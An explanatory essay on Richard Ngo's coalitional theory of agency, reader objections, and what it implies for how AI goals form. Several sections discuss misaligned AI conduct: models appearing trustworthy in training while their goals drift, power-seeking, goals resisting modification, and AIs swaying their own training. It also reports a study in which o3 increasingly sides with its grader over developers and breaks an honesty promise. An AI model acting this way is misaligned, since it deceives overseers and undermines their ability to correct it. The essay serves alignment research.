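# What Richard Ngo's scale-free theory of agency implies for AI alignment, and how other researchers responded

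## What Ngo means by treating an agent as a coalition

Coalitional agency is an unfinished theory of what an intelligent agent is. The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes that any agent, meaning anything that forms a picture of the world and acts to influence it, consists of smaller agents, or subagents, that cooperate and compete. The idea matters for AI safety because much of the worry about advanced AI is that a system with one fixed goal would pursue it at the expense of everything people care about. An AI made of many bargaining subagents might behave differently, and some of them might resist moving toward a single goal. In *Coalitional agency* (2024), Ngo also suggests that a subagent that sided with people might gain influence over the others because it could warn humans about them.

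In the podcast episode *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan (2022) introduced Ngo as an OpenAI researcher on governance and forecasting who had previously worked as a research engineer at DeepMind and designed the course AGI Safety Fundamentals. By March 2025, Ngo had left OpenAI to work independently on several projects, of which this theory was the most fundamental.

Ngo developed the theory in four main essays on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety theory first appears. *Value systematization* (October 2023) describes how an agent might come to treat its old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. *Coalitional agency* (July 2024) adds the idea that existing goals might bargain to protect themselves. *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* (March 2025) states the theory most fully, and *Well foundedness as an organizing principle of healthy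 minds* (April 2025) discusses what keeps conflicts inside a coalition from spreading.

### Two theories that Ngo wants to join

Ngo uses "a theory of intelligent agency" to mean a single mathematical framework for both understanding the world and influencing it. He sees two serious candidates and thinks each lacks something the other has.

Expected utility maximization is the standard account in economics and game theory. The agent has beliefs, in the form of probabilities, and goals, in the form of a utility function that gives every outcome a score. For each available action $a$ it computes

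$$EU(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose an agent gives rain a 30% chance, scores staying dry at 10 and scores getting wet at 0. Going out without an umbrella is then worth 7, and the agent will carry one as long as the nuisance costs it less than 3.

Ngo grants that this works well for one-off choices among fixed options, but he objects to applying it to agents that make long series of choices and learn new concepts along the way. The framework treats beliefs and goals as separate, yet a real agent builds both from the same concepts, so both change when the concepts do. *Coalitional agency* describes a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get their soul into heaven, and who then learns that neither souls nor heaven exist. Updating the probability of heaven does not settle what this person should now want. Ngo also points out that agents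 often act on habits they learned by trial and error, well before they have any belief about why the habits work. Reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen whatever behavior preceded them, describes this better than a calculation over beliefs and goals does.

Active inference, the other candidate, comes from neuroscience, particularly the work of Karl Friston. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, explained it in an interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024). In the older picture of perception, the brain processes signals from the eye step by step into something abstract. In the newer one, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and only the errors in those predictions travel back up. Active inference extends this to action. If I predict that I will soon be holding a cup of tea, but my hand is empty, I can remove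 the error by dropping the prediction or by picking up the cup.

Reducing prediction error doesn't by itself explain preferences, since a system that did only that would seek out a dull environment. The usual answer is that some predictions cannot change. On Kulveit's account, evolution fixed the expectation of a normal body temperature, so a chilled person can't just learn to expect being cold. The person instead learns to expect to be wearing a sweater outdoors, and that expectation works as a goal. Ngo adopts this view, treating a goal as a belief so rigid that changing the world is easier than revising it.

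Active inference contains expected utility maximization as a special case. The agent's goals can be written as a probability distribution over outcomes, with the logarithm of each probability serving as that outcome's utility. An agent that "expects" to be warm with probability 0.99 and cold with probability 0.01 then assigns warmth a utility that is log 99, or about 4.6 units, higher than that of cold. Setting aside the value of gathering information, it acts to maximize expected utility. The theory Ngo is building on is still unsettled, though. Kulveit told Filan that the predictive account of perception is fairly uncontroversial in neuroscience but that its extension to action is disputed, and he compared the state of the mathematics to quantum mechanics in the 1920s.

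Ngo thinks active inference lacks an account of conflict between goals. Economists can describe how two utility maximizers play games, make threats or strike deals. As far as Ngo knows (he calls his understanding of active inference incomplete), nobody can yet describe two goals doing these things inside one active inference agent. He considers this a serious gap because the biggest obstacle to one goal is often another goal in the same agent, and any goal that can learn from experience will learn ways to avoid or win such conflicts.

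### What a coalition would need

Ngo wants the theory to be scale-free, meaning that the same account should fit a part of a person's mind, the person, their employer and their country. Active inference in its current form is not scale-free, because it describes an agent's parts as cooperating with each other and the agent as acting strategically toward outsiders, which treats one level as the real one.

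However, the level of the individual organism or model may be special. A reader on LessWrong objected that natural selection acts on organisms whose parts survive or die together, which gives the parts of one animal a reason to cooperate that two neighbors lack. Similarly, developers mostly train language models one at a time. Ngo expects a scale-free theory because of his impression that minds, firms and states have many similarities. The objection gives some reason to expect milder conflict within an agent than between agents, even if the mechanisms turn out to be alike.

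The other requirement is that the coalition's way of making decisions be incentive-compatible, so that each participant does best by being honest and following the rules. Ngo's example is the old method for sharing a cake, "I cut, you choose". The person with the knife knows that the other will take the better piece, and so does best to cut two pieces that they would be equally happy with. The chooser does best by taking the piece they prefer. Nobody has to report how much they like cake, whereas a referee who asked would be inviting exaggeration. (The method isn't airtight. A cutter who knows that the other person only cares about the icing can cut unevenly and come out ahead.)

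Ngo thinks that the subagents in a coalition would bargain over procedures like this one instead of over outcomes, because they cannot list every situation they will face. He gives some very simple candidates: each subagent makes all decisions of one type, the coalition picks a subagent at random for each decision, or one subagent chooses another to delegate to. Each of these gives subagents a kind of control that extends to problems no one foresaw.

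One LessWrong reader thought that requiring incentive compatibility ruled out almost nothing. Under the revelation principle, a standard result in economics, one can make any procedure incentive-compatible by counting the participants' scheming as part of it. The reader preferred to measure how far a group is a single agent by how much it loses to internal friction. This seems a fair objection to defining a coalition by incentive compatibility, but a weaker one to the specific mechanisms Ngo later proposes, since one can check whether each rewards honesty.

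### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo starts from an active inference agent and defines a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals within it. A strict standard of consistency gives tiny subagents, such as the beliefs and desires about one object, while a loose one gives subagents as large as an ideology. All of them can draw on many of the same facts and memories. Ngo thinks many of the important ones are so sophisticated that any description of them would also have to apply to a whole human. He then replaces three parts of the active inference agent.

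**Beliefs.** The standard way to combine subagents' predictions is to average them, with more weight on the more confident ones, and to assign credit by confidence too. A subagent can gain from this by guessing what the others will say and adjusting its own answer accordingly. Ngo would use a prediction market instead. Suppose a share that pays 1 if it rains is selling for 0.40. A subagent that puts the chance of rain at 70% expects to make 0.30 on each share, so it buys, which pushes the price up. The price serves as the whole agent's belief. Subagents can specialize in what they know, and any that spots a contradiction, such as prices for "rain" and "no rain" that add up to more than 1, can make money by selling both until the contradiction is gone. Logical induction, developed by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, is an existing formal model of this kind, in which simple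 traders bet on whether mathematical statements are true.

A market works less well for choosing plans. Someone who expects a complicated plan to happen can profit by predicting any one part of it, but someone who wants it to happen has to get every part right, which requires controlling many things at once. Active inference chooses plans by minimizing expected free energy. Ngo says he is confused about how this works, but suspects that picking the single plan with the highest value gives each subagent a reason to exaggerate the value of its own. He suggests having subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan, with the winner collecting whatever reward follows. A subagent that bids 12 for an expected reward of 10 would then expect to lose 2. The idea comes from a framework called bounded rational inductive agents, which Filan describes as an auction in one's head among many tiny agents.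 Ngo calls his use of it a hunch. Another reader objected that a subagent might overbid on purpose, to mislead its rivals and profit later.

**Values.** Ngo uses voting to decide what the agent should want, which neither earlier device does. A bet on rain pays out when the day is over, but no event settles whether kindness matters more than curiosity. He follows a proposal by Toby Newberry and Toby Ord for a "parliament" of moral views that votes by random ballot, so an option with 60% of the votes has a 60% chance of winning. Because the rule involves chance, it escapes Arrow's impossibility theorem, which says that no non-random rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The rule also rewards compromise. Suppose two subagents each have half the votes and opposite favorites, but a third option would give each of them 80% of what it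 wants. If each votes for its favorite, each can expect about half of what it wants. If both vote for the third option, each gets 80% for certain. Many such deals, each building on earlier ones, would form coalitions within coalitions. Ngo notes that the scheme has a flaw, because once deals are possible, a subagent gains by starting from an extreme position and demanding concessions in return for moderating it.

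Beliefs and values may not need different mechanisms. Another reader pointed to the Jeffrey–Bolker version of expected utility theory, which represents preferences as a second probability distribution alongside the first. This suggests running two markets of the same type. The reader acknowledged that bets about values would still be hard to settle.

### The hypothesis and how far it has got

Utility maximizers who want to join forces bargain about a decision procedure. The procedure they end up with may have no beliefs or goals of its own, in which case it is hard to call it an agent. In the active inference agent, with its market, auctions and votes, the market prices give the beliefs of the whole and the result of the vote gives its goals. Ngo's coalitional agency hypothesis is that maximizers who bargained under ideal conditions would, in many cases, settle on something like this active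 inference agent.

Nobody has proved this. Ngo's main support is work by Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, on what Critch calls negotiable reinforcement learning. Critch studied utility maximizers who share control of one system and disagree about the future, and found that they should bet their influence on the disagreement, so that whoever predicts correctly ends up in charge. Ngo takes this as evidence that bargainers would arrive at some form of prediction market by default. That inference is reasonable, but it covers only the first of the three mechanisms, and Ngo cites no comparable result for auctions or votes.

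Ngo described the theory as "all speculative and vague" in 2024, and still called it vague and tentative in a March 2025 essay that ended by asking for collaborators with strong mathematical skills. One reader of *Coalitional agency* complained that it never gave a model of what a goal is. The April 2025 essay left this problem unsolved, and Ngo says he cannot yet precisely define its central notion, well-foundedness. The theory so far consists of a set of proposals, some of which rest on formal work by other people, and a conjecture about how they fit together.

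### Where the idea comes from, and who else works on it

Ngo credits the basic picture to Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986), which described a mind as a large collection of simpler agents. Garrabrant's series of essays on "geometric rationality" influenced him more directly, persuading him that the result of a bargain need not obey the usual axioms of expected utility.

Kulveit had independently reached a similar view in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), which called a good mathematics for agents made of agents a critical missing piece in AI alignment. Kulveit uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test, under which something counts as an agent if ascribing beliefs and desires to it is useful for predicting it. A corporation often passes this test, but a crowd in a shopping mall does not. Game theory handles relations between agents on the same level, such as two people or two states.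 Kulveit wants an equally good theory of relations between levels, which could formally describe what it means for a company to want more loyal employees, or for a cult to drain its members of their own agency. The cult is hard to describe with existing tools because its members approve of what they are doing and their utility functions match the cult's.

Kulveit asks that the theory be rich enough for real situations, that its objects have something like intentions, and that the whole be the same type of object as its parts. Ordinary voting theory fails the last condition because it takes in agents and produces a decision or a contract rather than another agent. Ngo's voting mechanism would fail it too on its own, so his account depends on his claim that the complete arrangement has beliefs and goals.

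A reviewer of Kulveit's post on LessWrong was not fully convinced by the hierarchy but agreed that someone should work out when a system of agents counts as one agent, and sketched a toy answer. In that answer, a choice shows intent if it is the single best choice under some beliefs and some utility function. Suppose two players each flip a fair coin to choose heads or tails. Each may have a good reason to flip, if each thinks the other's move depends on their own and wants to be unpredictable. But no utility function over the pair of results makes flipping two coins strictly better than every fixed pair of moves, so the pair has no intent even though both players do.

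Few people work on any of this. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts Ngo's March 2025 essay in a category called "Aligning what?", under the wider heading "Multi-agent first". The category covers attempts to align things other than the single AI system, including institutions, economies and the drives within one AI. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* page also lists Kulveit's post there. Arb Research estimates that the whole category occupies the equivalent of 5 to 10 full-time researchers, against more than 500 for the everyday work of adjusting models' behavior through training. These figures are rough. The reviewers say they spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in almost any of the work.

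## How an AI's goals would form and change on this view

Ngo came to coalitional agency through a worry about what happens to an AI's values as it becomes more intelligent. *Value systematization* starts with a comparison to physics, where Newton's mechanics survived Einstein as a special case of a more general theory. Ngo thinks people sometimes do the same with their values. Someone with ordinary intuitions about honesty, kindness and fairness may become a utilitarian, who cares about total welfare and sees the other values as usually good ways to increase it. This person behaves as before in most situations but no longer values honesty for its own sake, and so may lie whenever a lie does more good.

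Conservatism, an agent's tendency to preserve its existing values and goals, limits how far it simplifies its values, much as the need to fit the data limits how far scientists simplify their beliefs. People differ in how they weigh simplicity against conservatism. Ngo thinks utilitarianism appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than conservatism, and notes that hardly anyone feels the urge to systematize their taste in food.

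### From many values to a few

Ngo expects an AI to pick up a mixture of values early in training, because acting on them earns reward. Users approve of some of these, such as obedience and honesty. They approve of others, such as curiosity or gaining access to more tools, only in some contexts. And they reward some by mistake, such as stockpiling resources or appearing trustworthy when the AI isn't. Ngo thinks an AI with this mixture would behave acceptably at first, since turning against people would conflict with many of its values at once.

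Suppose an AI values curiosity, gaining tools and stockpiling resources. Each matters only in some situations, but power over the world would help with all of them. If the AI comes to value power itself, and sees the other three as examples of it, it has a reason to seek power even when none of the three applies. The same process can be benign. An AI that values obedience and human morality might come to value doing what a person would have wanted in some idealized setting, which could lead it to question an order that rests on a mistake.

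Ngo worries that people would find it hard to predict or detect which way this goes. It might also happen late. He compares the AI to a politician who sincerely promises to govern well, but only thinks seriously about what to do with power after winning the election.

Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, which favors systematization, but gradient descent, the standard training method, changes them in small steps, which favors conservatism. Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. For example, an AI that values acquiring resources might end up valuing just money if it then trains only in settings where money is the sole resource. Value concretization could sometimes help people. If an AI behaves well only for the sake of a hidden goal, and that goal rarely affects what it does, further training might remove the goal as needless complexity.

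A reader of the essay asked why an agent would replace its values. If an AI cares about Alice and Bob, it may find that improving the whole economy is a good way to help them, but the reader argued that it should still treat the economy as a means. In the reader's view, people drift toward abstract values because they forget which was the means and which was the end. Ngo agreed that this is probably part of the explanation, but argued that the old values are often too vague to go back to. For example, people who follow moral rules may think it right to pull a lever that diverts a trolley toward one person and wrong to push someone onto the tracks, while also thinking that using a lever or one's hands makes no moral difference. Their original values can't settle this because they don't give a consistent answer. Ngo's reply works better for vague values like these than for precise ones, such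 as the reader's other example of wanting a gear to turn once a minute.

### The argument for squiggle-maximizers

In the essays leading up to *Coalitional agency*, Ngo described the extreme result of this process, a squiggle-maximizer that fills the universe with some simple pattern people find worthless. He was trying to reconstruct an argument associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, and said he wasn't claiming to endorse it.

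Ngo argues that intelligence is largely the ability to find patterns, which let an agent represent the world more compactly. As AIs become more intelligent, they would therefore face pressure to simplify their goals as well as their beliefs. Ngo suggests that the simplest goals are ones an agent can evaluate by adding up many small parts without considering how the parts interact. They also have no boundaries that are hard to define. A modest-sounding goal like "make as many squiggles as possible in this room" requires a definition of a room that covers every edge case, and "everywhere I can reach" is easier to define. A goal with both properties would look much like filling the universe with copies of something tiny.

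Training might not prevent an AI's goals from getting simpler. An AI that knows it is in training could behave well to win people's trust, whatever its goals. Its goals would then have little effect on its behavior, so they could keep getting simpler without reducing its reward.

One objection is that a shorter description of a goal doesn't make it a different goal. Suppose an AI has to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10, and then learns the concept of even numbers. It can now describe its task in fewer words, but the task is the same. Ngo replied with the example of someone who wants to reach the edge of the earth and then learns that the earth is round. To preserve this goal exactly, they would have to keep imagining a world in which the photos from space are fake and physics is wrong. It's much simpler to adopt a new goal, such as going into space or reaching the poles. This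 seems right, but it shows only that some goals have to change when concepts do, not that they change into squiggles.

Ngo also came to think that intelligence requires less compression than the argument assumes. A park ranger who learns evolutionary theory could forget many facts about animals and work them out again when needed, but it's faster to remember them and use the theory to organize them. So Ngo replaced the claim about compression with a weaker one, that intelligence pushes an agent to organize what it knows under a few fundamental ideas. Those ideas need not be about molecules, and a superintelligence would still have concepts at many scales. "Maximizing power" might therefore be a simple goal for it and much closer to what it originally valued. Ngo thinks "maximizing human flourishing" might not be far behind.

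The objection Ngo found most compelling is that the AI itself would resist coming to value squiggles. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with almost any goal have a reason to preserve it, because a future self with a different goal won't pursue the current one. To earlier versions of the AI, squiggles would be an alien thing to want. Human efforts to prevent the change might fail against a superintelligence, but the AI would have this reason to resist however intelligent it became.

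Even if the argument for squiggles fails, most of the worry about misaligned AI would remain. A defender of the prediction told Ngo that the size and simplicity of the squiggles didn't matter, only that the result would be worthless even to someone with very broad sympathies. This person guessed that roughly one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles. Ngo accepts that conservatism counts mainly against squiggle-maximization, not against other bad goals. An AI that started out wanting power could be very conservative about it.

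### Goals that bargain

Total conservatism isn't workable either, since concepts change as an agent learns, and the medieval believer who insisted on saving a soul would have to act on ever stranger hypotheticals. Ngo's proposal for how an AI would trade off the two pressures, which he calls the coalitional frame, rests on three premises:

- An AI's goals act as subagents that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves.
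- The AI also has a goal of making its goals more systematic, and the existing goals bargain with it over how they will change.
- Outside incentives don't dominate the AI's behavior, but they affect how strong each goal's bargaining position is and how easily the goals can make binding agreements.

For example, suppose an AI values both honesty and good results. The drive to systematize would push it to value only good results and treat honesty as one way to get them. The part that values honesty might accept this for small matters if the AI never lies to its developers. This outcome is less tidy than a single goal, but the AI still places some value on honesty for its own sake.

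On this view, an AI's eventual goals depend heavily on its initial ones. A goal that formed early might keep its influence even after other parts of the AI became far more intelligent, just as Ngo's childhood goals still affect what he does.

Ngo concludes that AIs may themselves resist becoming squiggle-maximizers if their existing goals have enough bargaining power. Squiggle-maximization would then be the extreme case in which the drive to systematize can always override those goals. He also concludes that safeguards might help even if an AI could defeat them, because a subagent able to warn people about other subagents might gain influence without ever issuing a warning.

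The second conclusion depends on the threat being credible, which requires that people are listening and that the other subagents can't silence the one that might speak up. Bargaining also doesn't inherently favor good goals, since a coalition could protect a habit of stockpiling resources as easily as it protects honesty. Ngo pointed out in *Value systematization* that negotiations inside an AI could leave some of its values with almost no power.

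### Do parts of a mind protect themselves?

Ngo concedes that the premises are far from obvious. When he set them out in 2024, researchers were still debating whether AIs understood their own situation, and he called it even more speculative to claim that parts of an AI do. He defends the claim by arguing that people's inner conflicts are hard to describe without attributing this kind of understanding to parts of a person. He finds the premise plausible for large subagents, such as an entire worldview, but less so for smaller ones.

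LessWrong readers disagreed about whether goals in the human mind plan against each other. One, who had spent a couple of decades in computational neuroscience, argued that the brain can only do one piece of strategic planning at a time, so goals compete for the use of this ability but don't plan against each other in the background. Another thought that self-deception, especially about status, was strong evidence that they do. Even if goals take turns, they can still interfere with each other. In an example from the discussion, a person who is trying to save money buys a pizza very quickly so as not to notice the cost. This suggests a weaker version of Ngo's premise, in which a goal protects itself only while it controls the whole mind.

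Another reply to Ngo distinguished managed from unmanaged agency. Suppose an agent wants caffeine and starts a process for getting coffee, but the coffee machine is broken and the agent settles for tea. The agent doesn't want the coffee process to keep pushing for a trip to the café. Minds therefore have good reason to restrict the processes they create, for instance by limiting what those processes can consider or by shutting them down. Alternatively, they can select processes they trust to cooperate. If most of an AI's subagents are restricted or trusted in these ways, few will defend themselves as Ngo's premise requires. The reply also suggested that close management weakens subagents, so AIs under less control might outcompete the rest.

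Another problem with the premise about bargaining is that developers decide how an AI changes in training. A goal has no leverage if gradient descent simply overwrites it. Ngo answers that AIs will eventually be able to influence their training, for example by helping to produce the data, behaving in ways that affect what they learn, or persuading the people in charge. That makes the premise more plausible for future AIs with a large role in their own development than for a model that is only being trained. Ngo leaves open what would make bargains between subagents binding.

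### What training does to models' goals

In 2023, Ngo gave the example of an AI that valued obedience and appearing trustworthy, and systematized these values into the goal of getting high reward. The best recent evidence on how training changes goals comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether something like this happened to OpenAI's model o3. The paper used copies of o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

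A model that wants to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, normally behaves just like one that wants to do what its developers intend. To separate the two, the researchers made two versions of each copy. They trained one on thousands of invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. For the other they swapped these preferences. Both versions then faced a coding task in which they had to either break a promise of honesty or leave the task unfinished. The measure is the gap

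$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often the model does $f$, here breaking the promise. In the first term the model believes that the grader $G$ favors $f$ and the developer $D$ opposes it, and in the second it believes the reverse. A late copy of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an early copy the figures were 40% and 24%, a gap of only 16.

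Højmark and colleagues saw a similar trend when they averaged the results of 14 coding tests that used harmless preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. As training went on, o3 more often followed the grader's preference over those of users and developers, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. The size of the trend varied from test to test, and they limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tried.

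The effect doesn't seem to be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after this type of training, and didn't find it. One person's course project on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce reward-seeking.

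Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to make models rely more on pleasing the grader, because that strategy scores well in many environments. This fits Ngo's expectation that values will broaden. But it also means training could broaden them without the AI having any drive to systematize, in which case the existing goals would have nothing to bargain with.

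Nobody designed these studies to test Ngo's theory, and they don't show whether o3 contains subagents. A single agent that had learned to care about its grader could behave just like a coalition in which a reward-seeking part had gained power. The studies also don't show that o3 was protecting its goals. A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake or to keep some other goal from being modified, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these motives.

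Ngo doubts that reward would be the final goal. "High reward" has no clear meaning once training stops, so he expects further systematization to favor goals that also apply outside training. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that an AI could instead care about reward only in cases that end up in its training data. Ngo thinks such a goal would have too many messy edge cases to last.

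### Looking for subagents inside a network

Researchers would probably have to look inside the model to tell a coalition from a single agent. Ngo's plan is to first develop a mathematical theory of how subagents interact, then search neural networks for the patterns it predicts. Next, he would work out which behaviors go with each subagent, to map the AI's motivations. Finally, he would monitor the subagents' activity for signs of lying or other unusual behavior. He bases the search on work by Burns and colleagues (2022), who looked for beliefs inside networks using patterns that probability theory predicts.

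Ngo hopes that the largest subagents might explain, say, 80% of the variation in an AI's choices, and the next level down 80% of the rest, for a total of 96%. These numbers are only illustrative. He is still working on the mathematical theory, and he accepts that small subagents could sometimes combine to produce behavior that a map of the larger subagents wouldn't predict.

One reader expected current networks to be "kludgy messes" without any neat structure of subagents. Another replied that if AIs develop this structure as they become more powerful, traces of it should already be visible, and the theory should work better on more capable systems. This makes the plan testable, although early failures could easily be excused on the grounds that the systems weren't capable enough yet.

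Kulveit expects the first artificial general intelligence to be composite in roughly the way a human mind is. A critic raised a related objection, that subagents are a poor model of the human mind and that the first such AIs will have separate components with different abilities and tendencies, none of them much like agents. Existing research on the internals of neural networks doesn't settle this disagreement. Højmark and colleagues describe work by Anthropic showing that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to cheat in, and that suppressing its representation of the grader changes its behavior. But a model can represent a grader without containing a part that has its own goals.

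Shard theory, developed by Alex Turner and others, describes something closer to what current networks might contain. A shard is a learned tendency that activates in certain situations. For example, a baby rewarded for drinking juice learns to grab juice in front of it, and later to turn around when the juice is behind it. Turner has reported evidence of several such tendencies in a network trained to solve mazes.

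Ngo's subagents are meant to be far more sophisticated than shards. Shard theorists estimated that most shards pursue goals only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does. Ngo wants to know how simple tendencies combine into agents that can plan and negotiate, and he complained that shard theory skips this question. Turner agreed that the gap was substantial. Ngo's own theory has much the same gap, since it begins with subagents that can already bargain.

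Even if researchers found the subagents, they might not be able to predict what the coalition would do. One reader argued that a safe AI needs stable goals, so that it keeps pursuing known outcomes as it learns new things. The reader thought conflict between imperfectly rational subagents was too messy to guarantee this, but admitted that no rival theory at this stage can guarantee it either. Another reader asked why goals must be stable if the AI changes them through a process it would endorse on reflection. Ngo's theory fits the second standard better, because his subagents agree on procedures and leave the outcomes open. People would then have to judge whether a procedure was safe without knowing which goals it would produce.

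## Whether a capable coalition turns into a single maximizer

An AI might be a coalition of subagents only temporarily. If skilled bargainers always merge into one expected utility maximizer, Ngo's theory gives no reason to expect advanced AI to differ from the single-minded agent that safety researchers have long worried about. Any part of the AI that cared about people would influence the terms of the merger but have no separate power afterwards. The standard theory of how utility maximizers combine implies that they do merge this way, but Ngo thinks that theory leaves out what makes real coalitions work.

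### Dividing ten cakes

The standard theory rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that two agents and the group they form all maximize expected utility and agree on the probabilities, and that the group never goes against a preference both agents share. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

$$U = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2$$

Ngo's counterexample has two agents, Alice and Bob, dividing ten cakes. Each values every extra cake as much as the last. If the weights are 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, giving Alice everything scores 6, an even split scores 5 and giving Bob everything scores 4. The merged agent therefore gives Alice all ten, and it would do the same if her weight were only slightly higher than Bob's. With equal weights, every division scores 5, so the merged agent is indifferent and a tiny bribe could sway it. Alice and Bob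 might both want it to value fairness, but they can't add that value if they are limited to a weighted sum of what each already wants. In an AI, a subagent that cared about people could get nothing despite having 40% of the weight.

The result depends on each extra cake being worth as much as the last. If each party instead values $n$ cakes at $\sqrt{n}$, the same weights give Alice about 6.9 cakes and Bob about 3.1. A LessWrong reader made this point about diminishing returns, and also argued that Alice and Bob could benefit from a merger even without them. Suppose the merged agent has 10 units of money. Cakes cost 1 unit each for one party and 1.25 for the other, and each party is equally likely to have the lower cost. If the agent spends everything on the party with the lower cost, that party gets 10 cakes, so each can expect 5 before knowing the costs. If it splits the money evenly, one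 party gets 5 cakes and the other gets 4, so each can expect 4.5. Both should therefore prefer in advance that the agent spend everything on one party, even though the other will get nothing.

Ngo agreed with this but replied that the deal fails once the bargaining is even slightly less idealized. The party whose cakes cost 1.25 could claim that they cost 0.9, receive the whole budget and buy eight cakes instead of getting none. If lying doesn't work, that party has a strong incentive to break the agreement. And when the two costs are close, an outsider could redirect all the money with a small subsidy. Ngo thinks these problems are treated as messy details in expected utility theory but suggest that the theory is missing something.

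The reader's example shows that a weighted sum can be fair in advance, but Ngo's reply shows that this fairness depends on honest information and reliable promises. He hasn't shown that subagents would lack these, and parts of one mind may be able to check on each other more easily than strangers can.

### The argument from efficiency

Another reader argued that any sensible merger produces a maximizer. If two AIs, Alice and Bob, merge, they should end up on the Pareto frontier, since otherwise some other merger would leave both better off. When Alice's expected utility is plotted against Bob's, the outcomes they can reach form a convex shape, because they can randomize between plans. Every point on the frontier therefore maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities, so an efficient merger gets the same result as a single agent maximizing that sum.

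The right weights pick out a single point where the edge curves, but they give every point the same score where it is flat, as with the ten cakes. Alice and Bob could then flip a coin to decide whose utility their agent will maximize, so that each expects five cakes.

Ngo objects that an expected utility maximizer can't prefer a coin flip to both of its possible results, and that whoever loses the flip will want to back out. The first objection is weak because Alice and Bob flip the coin before the merged agent exists. The second is stronger, and Ngo builds on it in his main reply, which is that agents can only carry out mergers they can construct and trust. Spouses who each handle some of the decisions will sometimes act inconsistently. It would be more efficient for one spouse to decide everything while giving full weight to the other's interests, but the other would be unwise to agree,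 since nothing would make the deciding spouse keep doing so. Ngo thinks countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason.

This explains why agents that can't trust each other would stop short of the frontier, but not why they would stay short of it if they later found a way to verify each other's intentions.

The reader who used the revelation principle against Ngo's definition of a coalition also thought Ngo had confused procedures with outcomes. Ngo had argued that nobody can build a weighted sum of people's utilities if the only way to learn them is to ask, because people can lie. But a market can reach the Pareto frontier without anyone reporting a utility, provided it is perfectly competitive, has no transaction costs and everyone in it has the same information. A group could then act like a single maximizer even though no one in it had calculated the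 sum. The reader is right that Ngo's argument about lying doesn't rule this out. However, the conditions exclude private information, which is what makes the lying Ngo worries about possible.

### Giving up the independence axiom

Ngo also draws on Garrabrant, who denies that a rational group has to maximize expected utility at all. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as an expected utility maximizer. According to *On The Independence Axiom*, three of these are relatively uncontroversial and the fourth, independence, does much of the work. It requires that mixing the same third possibility into two options never changes which one is better:

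$$A \preceq B \iff pC+(1-p)A \preceq pC+(1-p)B$$

Garrabrant's example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and they would choose Boston because Bob's preference is stronger. Then Bob learns of a job in California that he would love and has an 80% chance of getting. They agree to move to California if he gets it and to Atlanta if he doesn't. Since Bob had a good chance of getting what he wants, it seems fair to let Alice have her way in the remaining cases.

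In Garrabrant's model, Alice and Bob in effect multiply their expected utilities instead of adding them. Suppose Alice scores Atlanta at 5 and Boston and California at 2.5 each, while Bob scores Atlanta at 2, Boston at 6 and California at 10.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 5 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Boston | 2.5 | 6 | 8.5 | 15 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 3 | 8.4 | 11.4 | 25.2 |
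| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2.5 | 9.2 | 11.7 | 23 |

Adding the scores favors Boston whether or not California is possible. Multiplying them favors Boston if California is not possible but Atlanta if it is, and this switch breaks the axiom.

The usual defense of independence is that people who violate it can be exploited. If the job falls through, someone could offer to let the couple switch from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. They seem bound to accept, since they would have picked Boston if the job had never existed. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse, because they are following a plan they made before they knew the outcome, and they still think the plan is fair.

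One commenter thought both spouses would be better off if Bob compensated Alice for moving to Boston. Garrabrant replied that he was assuming they had no efficient way to do this. Another commenter pointed out that "Atlanta after missing out on the job" could count as a different outcome from plain "Atlanta". If outcomes are described in this much detail, the couple can have an ordinary utility function.

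The second objection makes it less important whether a coalition counts as a maximizer. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a similar point while defending expected utility theory. He argued that the theory doesn't require any particular design of mind, and that the test is roughly whether someone can exploit you. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that this strongly constrains only agents that care exclusively about the state of the world in the distant future. If an agent also cares about how it acts, such as whether it keeps its word, a utility function that includes those concerns can fit almost any behavior, so the theory no longer implies that the agent will seek power. So for AI safety, what an AI's utility function covers matters more than whether it has one.

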